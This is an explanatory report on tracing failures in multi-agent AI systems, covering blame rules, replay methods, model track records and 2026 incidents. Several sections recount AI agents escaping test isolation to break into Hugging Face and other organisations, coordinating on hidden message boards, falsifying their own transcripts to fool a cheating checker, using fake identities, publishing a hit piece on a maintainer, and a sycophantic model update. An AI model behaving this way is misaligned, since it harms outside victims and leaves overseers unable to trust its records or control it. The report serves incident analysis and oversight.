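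Experts also disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts, chosen through interviews and tests, marked every faulty step in 289 logs. They differed on the faulty step in up to about 60 per cent of cases, partly because they had different ideas of what a good run looks like. An expert who thinks that agents should search the web first will fault a team for starting to write code, while another will find that acceptable. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When a model answered several times, its answers often included the various steps that different experts had chosen.

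Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed rather better. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, they scored 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their definition gave more guidance on how to weigh an early error against a later failure to catch it, which is a choice about responsibility as much as about causes.

### The researcher, the verifier and the writer

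Suppose a trade magazine uses three agents to prepare a report on the timber market. The researcher states that oak prices rose by 14 per cent last year, although none of its sources gives a figure. The verifier has instructions to check every number against a source, but it approves the draft. The writer, which has instructions to use only approved text, publishes the figure.

Under the definition Liao and colleagues use, the researcher is at fault because its step was the earliest at which a correct action would have kept the false figure out of the report. Correcting the verifier would also have kept it out, but the verifier acted later.

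Chen and colleagues blame the verifier. They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and failure is not inevitable while an agent whose job is to catch the error has yet to act. Their example is almost the same as this one. The writer could also have prevented the error by leaving the figure out, but it is not at fault under either rule, because it acted last and had no duty to check.

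The duty-based rule depends on the verifier's instructions. If the verifier had been told to check only spelling, the researcher would be responsible for the same failure, so an investigator has to know what each agent's instructions required. The rule also clears the researcher whenever a competent checker comes later in the process. Human organisations seldom go that far. If an auditor misses a false entry, the firm will still blame the bookkeeper who made it.

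*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a way to divide the blame among agents by rerunning them, a method described more fully below. Suppose that in reruns the researcher invents a figure 30 per cent of the time, and the verifier misses 30 per cent of invented figures. The report goes wrong only if the researcher invents a figure and the verifier misses it.

| Researcher's step | Verifier's step | Chance of a false figure in the report |
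|---|---|---|
| As it happened | As it happened | 100% |
| As it happened | Rerun | 30% |
| Rerun | As it happened | 30% |
| Rerun | Rerun | 9% |

Rerunning only one agent's step, either the researcher's or the verifier's, lowers the chance of failure from 100 to 30 per cent. Each step then seems to account for 70 points, or 140 together, although the two steps raised the chance by only 91 points, from 9 to 100. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this double counting by averaging over the possible orders of putting the original steps back. Putting the researcher's step back first raises the chance from 9 to 30 per cent, or 21 points. Putting it back after the verifier's raises the chance from 30 to 100 per cent, or 70 points. The average is 45.5 points, and the verifier's share is the same, so the two shares add up to 91. Shah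 built an artificial case with this total, and his software recovered it almost exactly, with shares of 44 and 45 points.

The method can give a bad verifier only a small share of the blame, even though the magazine would still want to fix that verifier. If the verifier misses invented figures 90 per cent of the time, the researcher's share rises to 66.5 points and the verifier's falls to 6.5. This is because the calculation compares each step with what the same agent usually does, and this verifier usually misses invented figures.

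### Rerunning the past

An investigator can put an AI agent back in nearly the same situation it faced before a failure, which she cannot do with a human clerk. She restores the context that the sub-agent had just before it acted, changes one thing, and lets it continue. Unlike the instance that the manager asked for an explanation, the rerun instance has no information about the complaint or the investigation.

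The same model can respond differently to the same input, so one rerun proves little. Suppose the furniture maker reruns the sub-agent 20 times with its original context, and the sub-agent avoids the fraud 3 times. The furniture maker then adds the supplier's usual account number to the context and reruns it another 20 times, and the sub-agent avoids the fraud 14 times.

The correction raised the success rate by 55 percentage points, from 15 to 70 per cent. With only 20 reruns of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for that increase is wide, from about 30 to 80 points. Without the unchanged reruns, the firm would credit the correction with all 14 successes, including some that would have happened anyway. The unchanged reruns also show that the original payment was likely but not certain, so the firm can only estimate how likely the correction was to save the run.

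Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this comparison to score diagnoses directly. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock, and collected 62 runs in which an agent failed in a way it would usually repeat. Each of 13 models read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the situation before that step, took the proposed action, and let the original agent continue from there five times. They did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate from that of the replacement.

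The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 63. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. When the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 28 per cent of the time, so subtracting that rate made a large difference. Five of the 62 failures were not fixed by any model.

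In one run, an agent had to send a customer an e-mail about compensation, and the e-mail failed the final check. Nine models proposed replacing the e-mail. With their replacements, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the step just before and changed the amount of a refund. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five when the researchers left the refund unchanged. A reader might have found both diagnoses plausible.

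A model's agreement with other models was a poor guide to whether its diagnoses worked. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if Canale and Soulis had scored models by how often they named the step that most other models chose, but it ranked eighth by repair. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the final step lowered its average repair from 45 to 28 points. Diagnoses were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Luna, asked twice about the same 62 runs, named the same step both times in only 74 per cent of them, so an investigator who repeats the question may get a different culprit.

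A successful repair does not show which agent was at fault. Canale and Soulis point out that their score credits an intervention that works, even if it does not target the earliest cause. In the timber report, telling the writer to leave out the oak price would work every time, even if the writer didn't cause the error.

### What replay needs

To rerun a sub-agent, the investigator needs the exact model version. If the developer has retired that version, nobody can do the rerun, and if the developer has changed the model without changing its name, the reruns test a different model. Even the right version's output will vary between runs. Shah explains that model providers process many customers' requests together, and that tiny rounding differences can change a model's output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. He found that a model running alone on a local machine with fixed random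 numbers does reproduce its output exactly. Firms that use a provider's model have to run it repeatedly and compare rates.

The investigator also needs the tools' responses. A rerun must not pay the fraudster again, so a stand-in has to replace the payment tool and return the confirmation that the real one gave. This works until the corrected sub-agent does something the log has no response for, such as asking the bank who owns the account. In the simulated retailer, a program can answer any question an agent asks, but a real firm would have to guess the bank's reply. Shah excludes tools with real effects from the scope of his method and demonstrates it with imitation tools.

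In a rerun, what the agent reads must also match the state of the world. Suppose an agent wrongly refunds a customer at step 5, and the investigator deletes the refund from the agent's history but not from the accounts. The agent then continues from an impossible situation in which the customer has the money but the history shows no refund. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) advises starting the rerun before the error if the error changed anything outside the agent's context.

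Their own experiment shows how easily a restored situation can differ from the original. They saved snapshots of 24 situations in a test environment whose tools failed at random, and used a fixed program instead of a model so that any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each snapshot five times. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The environment drew its random failures from a fixed sequence of numbers, and the snapshots had not saved its position in that sequence, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Saving the position removed all the differences.

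In this experiment, none of those differences changed the final result, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such errors would change what a real model does. They argue that anyone who blames a failure on part of an agent's history should rerun the agent with that part changed, or use a method validated by such reruns, and should report how closely an unchanged rerun matches the original. The methods they reviewed do not report that comparison. Two language models each classified 41 papers that analyse agent failures, looking for studies that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from it. One model found only one such paper, and the other found three.

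### What is there to blame?

In the timber example, "the verifier" is a configured agent, and a new instance fills the role for every report. If an investigation traces a failure to "the verifier, step 2", the instance responsible no longer exists. The magazine can still use the finding to decide what to change for later reports. It can change the verifier's instructions, add a check that doesn't rely on the verifier, or use another model.

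Reruns help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the magazine gives the same draft to 20 new verifiers. If 18 of them approve the false figure, the role is badly designed or the model can't do the job, and clearer instructions or a different model may help. If only one approves it, the original verifier was probably unlucky, and rewriting its instructions will achieve little. A simple program that rejects any number without a source might catch more of the rare misses than a second verifier with the same weights, because its mistakes will differ from the first verifier's.

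The choice of rule matters less when the magazine is deciding what to change, because it can work on both the researcher's invention of figures and the verifier's approval of them. But it still has to decide where to focus its effort, and a rule that names only one agent can mislead it. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a study of more than 1,600 traces found that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Some failures come from a gap between two sets of instructions, with no agent at fault.

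A person usually draws broader lessons from a mistake than a written instruction gives an agent. A clerk deceived by a false invoice will probably also become wary of urgent payment requests and unfamiliar callers. An instruction to compare each account number with the supplier's file covers only account numbers. The firm can write a broader warning, but a vague one may lead the agent to hold up legitimate payments, so the firm should test any change on ordinary invoices as well as the fraudulent one. Developers can also train a model on past failures, which may teach it something more general, but the firm then has to test the new version.

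*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with several agents, concludes that even when developers find the cause of a failure, existing systems largely lack a way to use the diagnosis to change how the agents work together. Human teams sometimes adjust informally, as when colleagues start checking the work of someone who has made a bad mistake. Fresh instances don't adjust this way, so the owner has to make the changes for them.

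The people who set up the agents may remember their decisions, such as what the sub-agent should check and which payments could go out without a second opinion. The manager can ask them why they made those choices, whereas the new instance she questioned about the payment was not there when it was made.

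## What happened when real incidents had to be traced to agents?

The furniture maker in the earlier example owned the agent and its logs, and suffered the loss itself. In the best-known incidents of 2026, an agent harmed someone other than its owner, so the victim had part of the evidence and the owner had the rest.

### The intruder at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company noticed the intrusion itself and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But when it reported the intrusion to the police, it did not know whose agents they were. It had not determined which language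 model powered them, or even whether they used a provider's hosted model or one that anybody can download (eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*).

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards off to measure their full ability, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes what the company's staff and systems had detected, and when. The table compares this with what Hugging Face knew.

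| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal server | |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using these messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | |
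| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that the server is compromised; they take it offline and keep its storage | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents from the tests break into Hugging Face | The company finds the intruder and cuts off its access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
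| 19 July | A new alert leads to another ExploitGym run | |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and call the company | The company recognises credentials it has already replaced |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | |

So on 17 July OpenAI was making enquiries as a possible victim of its own agents. The alert two days later concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the alert led responders to an outside account where the agents had stored files, and they found the credentials there.

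Each company could then confirm the other's evidence. Besides the credentials, Hugging Face's own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server's name alone would not have proved that OpenAI was the source, because intruders often work through other people's machines, and OpenAI could have been hacked too. Identifying the owner took nine days from the first break-in and four from the public disclosure, and it depended on somebody at OpenAI looking at the right files.

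The earlier warnings are harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. By 27 June its responders had traced the activity to the right test and found the message board, so attribution had worked, and the failure was in the decision that followed. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered. OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

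Identifying the model took longer than identifying the owner. On 21 July OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and what it called "an even more capable" pre-release model. In August it described the pre-release model as an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that OpenAI also said the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its next flagship, Astra, was not involved.

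### Tracing 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

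The investigators could identify individual instances, at least by the pseudonyms the agents had given themselves. But how much they could trace depended on which transcripts OpenAI supplied. They first worked with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could tell who wrote only three of them. OpenAI later found six, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

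OpenAI then handed over 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for six more, leaving one unexplained. Given the sample size, the true share of messages with a traceable author could be as low as about 95 per cent. That is still far better than most firms could manage with a shared login.

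Only the larger set revealed that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, the transcript misreports a tool call. The agents wanted to deceive a program that they believed would check their work for cheating. Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test, though they point out that a more ambitious one might be undetectable. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

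Other gaps had more ordinary causes. Some transcripts broke off early. When an agent's working environment reset, its most recent activity disappeared from both the transcript and its own context. After one such reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The order of events across transcripts is therefore approximate.

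The investigators could not question the agents, because OpenAI had encrypted the research model and cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented the kind of rerun described in the previous section. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers instead. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and could not rule out that some of them had been deceptive.

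### Was any one agent to blame?

The records allow a fairly detailed account of who did what. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded on 8 July that the task was impossible and began asking other agents for help. The next day it passed its notes to a second instance with the same task and a larger budget, and that instance assigned work to hundreds of other agents. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from the second instance, directly or through intermediaries. The first agent also appears to have started the search for Hugging Face credentials, which a third agent found on 10 July.

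Removing any one of the three would probably not have prevented much, although an investigator who wanted a single culprit could have chosen any of them. Other agents had set up a separate message board five hours before PHASEONE10841 set up its own. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the main board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. When so many instances behave alike, the cause is more likely to be something they share.

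OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. It also found that training had rewarded earlier versions of the agents' conduct, such as probing the surrounding systems for a shortcut. In preliminary experiments, agents compromised outside infrastructure less than 1 per cent as often when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product. If that result holds up, the conduct depends heavily on how an agent is configured, and judging the model version alone would miss this.

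The research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. To tell whether it was more inclined to join than GPT-5.6 Sol, one would also need to know how many agents OpenAI launched from each model.

Accounts of the motive also differ. After reading Hugging Face's technical report, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching the company's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution to steal. The victim's logs recorded what the intruder took, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that contained evidence of its purpose. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of a model's motives, as the previous section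 showed, though here it agrees with what the agents wrote to one another.

### Who answered for the break-in

OpenAI answered as a company. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. OpenAI's report mentions on-call staff and leaders but assigns responsibility to none of them by name. This is an example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: one team had seen the messages in May, another group let the test run on in June, and somebody approved the restart on 7 July. All these people can still explain their decisions, but so far they have done so only inside the company.

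The outside investigators were a weak check on OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June and in practice covered 7 to 13 July, and it could redact any non-public information. The investigation excluded the company's response to the alerts and the adequacy of its safeguards, so the independent account covers the agents' conduct but not the decisions of the people who supervised them. The investigators say that the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They also say that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

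A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The six days that investigators had at OpenAI's invitation were still much better than nothing, and OpenAI provided more data when they showed that the data was incomplete.

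### Incidents that the operators reported

At Hugging Face the victim raised the alarm. Elsewhere the first public word came from whoever had been running the agents.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Better monitoring might have shortened the first part of the delay, the six weeks or more before OpenAI knew. Better identifiers or logs would not have shortened the rest, which lasted between ten days and nearly six weeks, because it depended on when people at OpenAI chose to report the access. A parliamentary hearing followed. A parliament is a stronger forum than invited researchers because it decides for itself what to ask.

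Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic had run the tests itself, as OpenAI had, and similarly named the model versions and the faulty set-up.

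In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent had used fake identities on the maintainer of an open-source project during cybersecurity testing. A maintainer decides which changes a project accepts, usually based only on an account name and the quality of the work. Fake identities make it hard for the maintainer to tell even how many parties are involved, but a tester can find this in the agent's record.

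Several organisations had similar incidents in the same months, which made attribution harder. Dubach notes that OpenAI had to clarify that its own incidents were separate from those involving the institute and Irregular, another organisation. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. A victim who recognises a behaviour from the news therefore can't infer from it whose agent was responsible.

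### An attack by an agent with no known owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the post's author as "an AI agent of unknown ownership" and the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

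He noticed at once, and so did many programmers. The rejected code, the reply and the blog post were all online, but they led only to an account. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case at the time, judged from the profile that the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own agents. OpenClaw had many users, any of whom might have been the agent's owner. GitHub could have suspended the account, but whoever ran the agent could presumably have opened another.

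More basically, it was unclear whether an AI had written the post at all. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and mentions that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained plenty of human activity passed off as AI. A person with a grudge could have written the post and blamed it on a program. Ars Technica withdrew its article on the affair because it contained quotations made up by an AI, so the news coverage did not make the evidence easier to follow.

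Shambaugh later published a post on the forensics of the case, followed by one called "The Operator Came Forward", so the owner became known to him by choosing to speak. Even then, the owner is the main witness to how independently the agent acted, and has an interest in the answer. Without the agent's instructions and trace, an outsider can't easily tell whether the agent decided to attack a critic or somebody told it to.

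### What decided whether anyone found the source

| Case | Who noticed first | Who could trace it | How long it took | Attributed to | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | OpenAI, with help from the victim's logs | 9 days from the first break-in | Two model versions, their training and an unsuitable test | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | 12 weeks until the report to the government | An OpenAI agent | OpenAI, with a parliamentary hearing |
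| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least 3 months for the earliest breach | Three models in misconfigured tests | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | Made public in August | An agent under test | The institute |
| matplotlib | The victim | The owner | Until the owner came forward | One agent's account, then its owner | The owner |

In the two cases where the victim spoke first, the victim could describe the harm in detail but could not identify its source. Hugging Face had specialists, thousands of log entries and the name of an OpenAI server, but on 16 July it still could not name the owner, just as a volunteer with a web browser could not in February. Owners could usually reconstruct much of what had happened once they looked. OpenAI could even connect individual messages to individual actions, although the instances that wrote the messages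 had ended weeks before. But OpenAI had kept full transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which few ordinary firms do, and the owner of one home-made agent may have kept almost nothing.

Identification therefore depended on the agent's owner having records, checking them and being willing to disclose what they contained. None of this is guaranteed. An owner who expects a lawsuit has a reason not to check them, and a criminal will not come forward.

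These cases also cannot show how often attribution succeeds, because only discovered incidents can be studied. The table leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed and those that victims blamed on ordinary hackers. The delays come only from cases that somebody eventually solved, so the typical delay across all incidents must be longer, and some will never be solved. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only after an alert about something else. Without that alert, the public record might still describe the intruder as an unknown group using an unknown model.

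## Can a model version earn a track record?

A model version can earn a track record even though each instance ends before it has much of one, because the version may do millions of jobs and all of them are evidence about the same weights. OpenAI could learn little by blaming any one of the 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack, but it could run agents again in a different set-up and compare how often they misbehaved.

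A model version's track record is in some ways better evidence than an employer has about a person. A bookkeeper who has handled 3,000 invoices learned from the early ones and was tired or distracted during some of the others, so her record describes a worker who kept changing. A version's weights do not change as it works, and 3,000 instances can handle as many invoices in an afternoon as she does in months.

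### What 3,000 clean results show

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has processed 3,000 invoices without a known mistake. Its failure rate need not be zero, since an agent that fails once in 10,000 invoices would get through 3,000 without a failure about 74 per cent of the time. What the firm can work out is the highest failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well. If each invoice has a chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 successes is

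(1 − p)^3000,

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. The firm can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bound assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If the firm's checks catch only half of all mistakes, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. It also applies only to invoices like those already in the record, but a fraudster looks for an invoice that the version gets wrong. Once he has found one, he can send it to every firm whose agent runs on that version, whereas one bookkeeper falling for a trick doesn't make bookkeepers elsewhere more likely to fall for it.

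In practice, nobody holds the whole record. The developer may see the requests, but only the customers find out whether the payments were right, and they have little reason to report a mistake they have already corrected.

### Shared blind spots

The more serious weakness is the assumption of independence. Suppose the 3,000 invoices came from 30 suppliers, 100 from each, and every supplier has its own layout. If the agent misreads a layout once, it will probably misread it again, so a supplier's second invoice tells the firm less than its first. Statisticians express this as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The number of tasks then has to be divided by the design effect:

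design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of tasks in each group. With 100 invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 3,000 invoices are worth only about 144 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 to about 2 per cent.

| How the 3,000 tasks are grouped | Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Failure rate below about |
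|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 groups of 100 | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 groups of 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 30 groups of 100 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 144 | 2% |
| 30 groups of 100 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 10% |
| 300 groups of 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,071 | 0.3% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured a correlation of 0.2 for invoices and the formula is only approximate when failures are rare. A firm cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it would need to see some failures to know whether they cluster. The last row suggests that a firm learns more by testing an agent on invoices from 300 suppliers than on many more invoices from the same 30.

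Researchers have found strong signs that different models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had picked among them at random, about 23 per cent would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did.

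*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. One pair, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. So a firm that buys a second model to check the first may catch fewer errors than it expects.

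Voting helps less when instances make the same errors. Suppose three instances read each invoice, the firm goes by the majority, and each instance is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 2.8 per cent of invoices. If they always make the same errors, the majority is also wrong on 10 per cent, and the firm has paid for two extra readings that don't improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, 87 per cent of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right.

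All three studies compare different models. Instances of one version have identical weights, so they should share even more blind spots than different models do, but the studies did not measure this. Asking several instances can average out chance variation between runs, but it does not correct a mistake that the weights make likely in every run.

### A record belongs to a set-up

A version's record concerns a single program, unlike the group records in Tirole's model. But that program can behave quite differently across deployments, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they ran with the instructions and software of the company's commercial coding product.

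Besides the obvious differences in instructions and tools, there are settings that most customers never see. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. A presence penalty makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written, which may be harmless in conversation but could matter when an agent has to copy the same account number into two forms. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers choose such settings differently and usually don't document them. In an earlier study, the company found that even a model developer's own service applied a presence penalty of about 1.5.

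Services offering the same named model can produce very different text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured how much the text from different services differed when they were given the same prompts. Text from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, a model Meta publishes for anyone to run, differed from the text produced by Meta's own weights about as much as text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from a different company. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also found large differences in how stable the same named model was, both between providers and within a single provider.

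One remedy is to keep a separate record for each configured agent, defined by its version, instructions, tools and type of task. But the narrower the definition, the fewer tasks each record covers. If a version has 3,000 clean results but only 40 came from agents with the furniture maker's instructions, a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent is still plausible based on those 40 alone. A firm that rewrites its agent's instructions every month may never collect many more results than that for any one set-up. It has to judge how similar other set-ups are to decide how much their results should count, and it cannot get that judgement from the statistics.

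### When the name stays and the model changes

A record is also of little use if the name on it no longer refers to the same weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The model was called "GPT-4o" throughout. Willison (2025) counted five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o since its launch, so a user who relied on "GPT-4o" over a year had dealt with several models.

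Outsiders could not easily tell what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions and found that they changed after the withdrawal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes planned fixes to both training and instructions. Altered instructions alone can cause trouble. In 2025, three altered sets of instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's model on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

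Those changes were visible because the models behaved so oddly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes. Some services return each word along with the probabilities the model gave to it and to several alternatives. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's interface to one model) and recorded these probabilities for the first word of the reply. The probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only if the values shifted from one day to the next by much more than was usual for that endpoint.

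Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all affected models with public weights, which a customer might have expected to be the most stable. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

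The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or new instructions, and it works only where a service returns probabilities. Of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace, 23 per cent did so. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect changes without probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always begins its reply to a given prompt with the same word. But for some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied for most likely, and the model sometimes uses one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the two words disappears from the replies.

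Using such prompts, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The most striking was at the provider Together AI, whose public changelog confirms that on 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have gone on adding the new model's results to the old model's record.

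Sometimes a developer or provider openly retires a version, and its track record stops growing. This may happen soon after the record becomes long enough to be informative, because successors often appear within months.

### When the weights stay and the service fails

The hardware and software that run a model can go wrong even if its weights and name don't change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) said that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded the responses of its Claude models between August and early September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

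In a notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic said that one bug had affected a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September. Anthropic later put that share at 16 per cent at its peak, according to Chauvin and colleagues. On 12 September, a week after another bug had ended, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Claude Opus 3 to the models that bug had affected.

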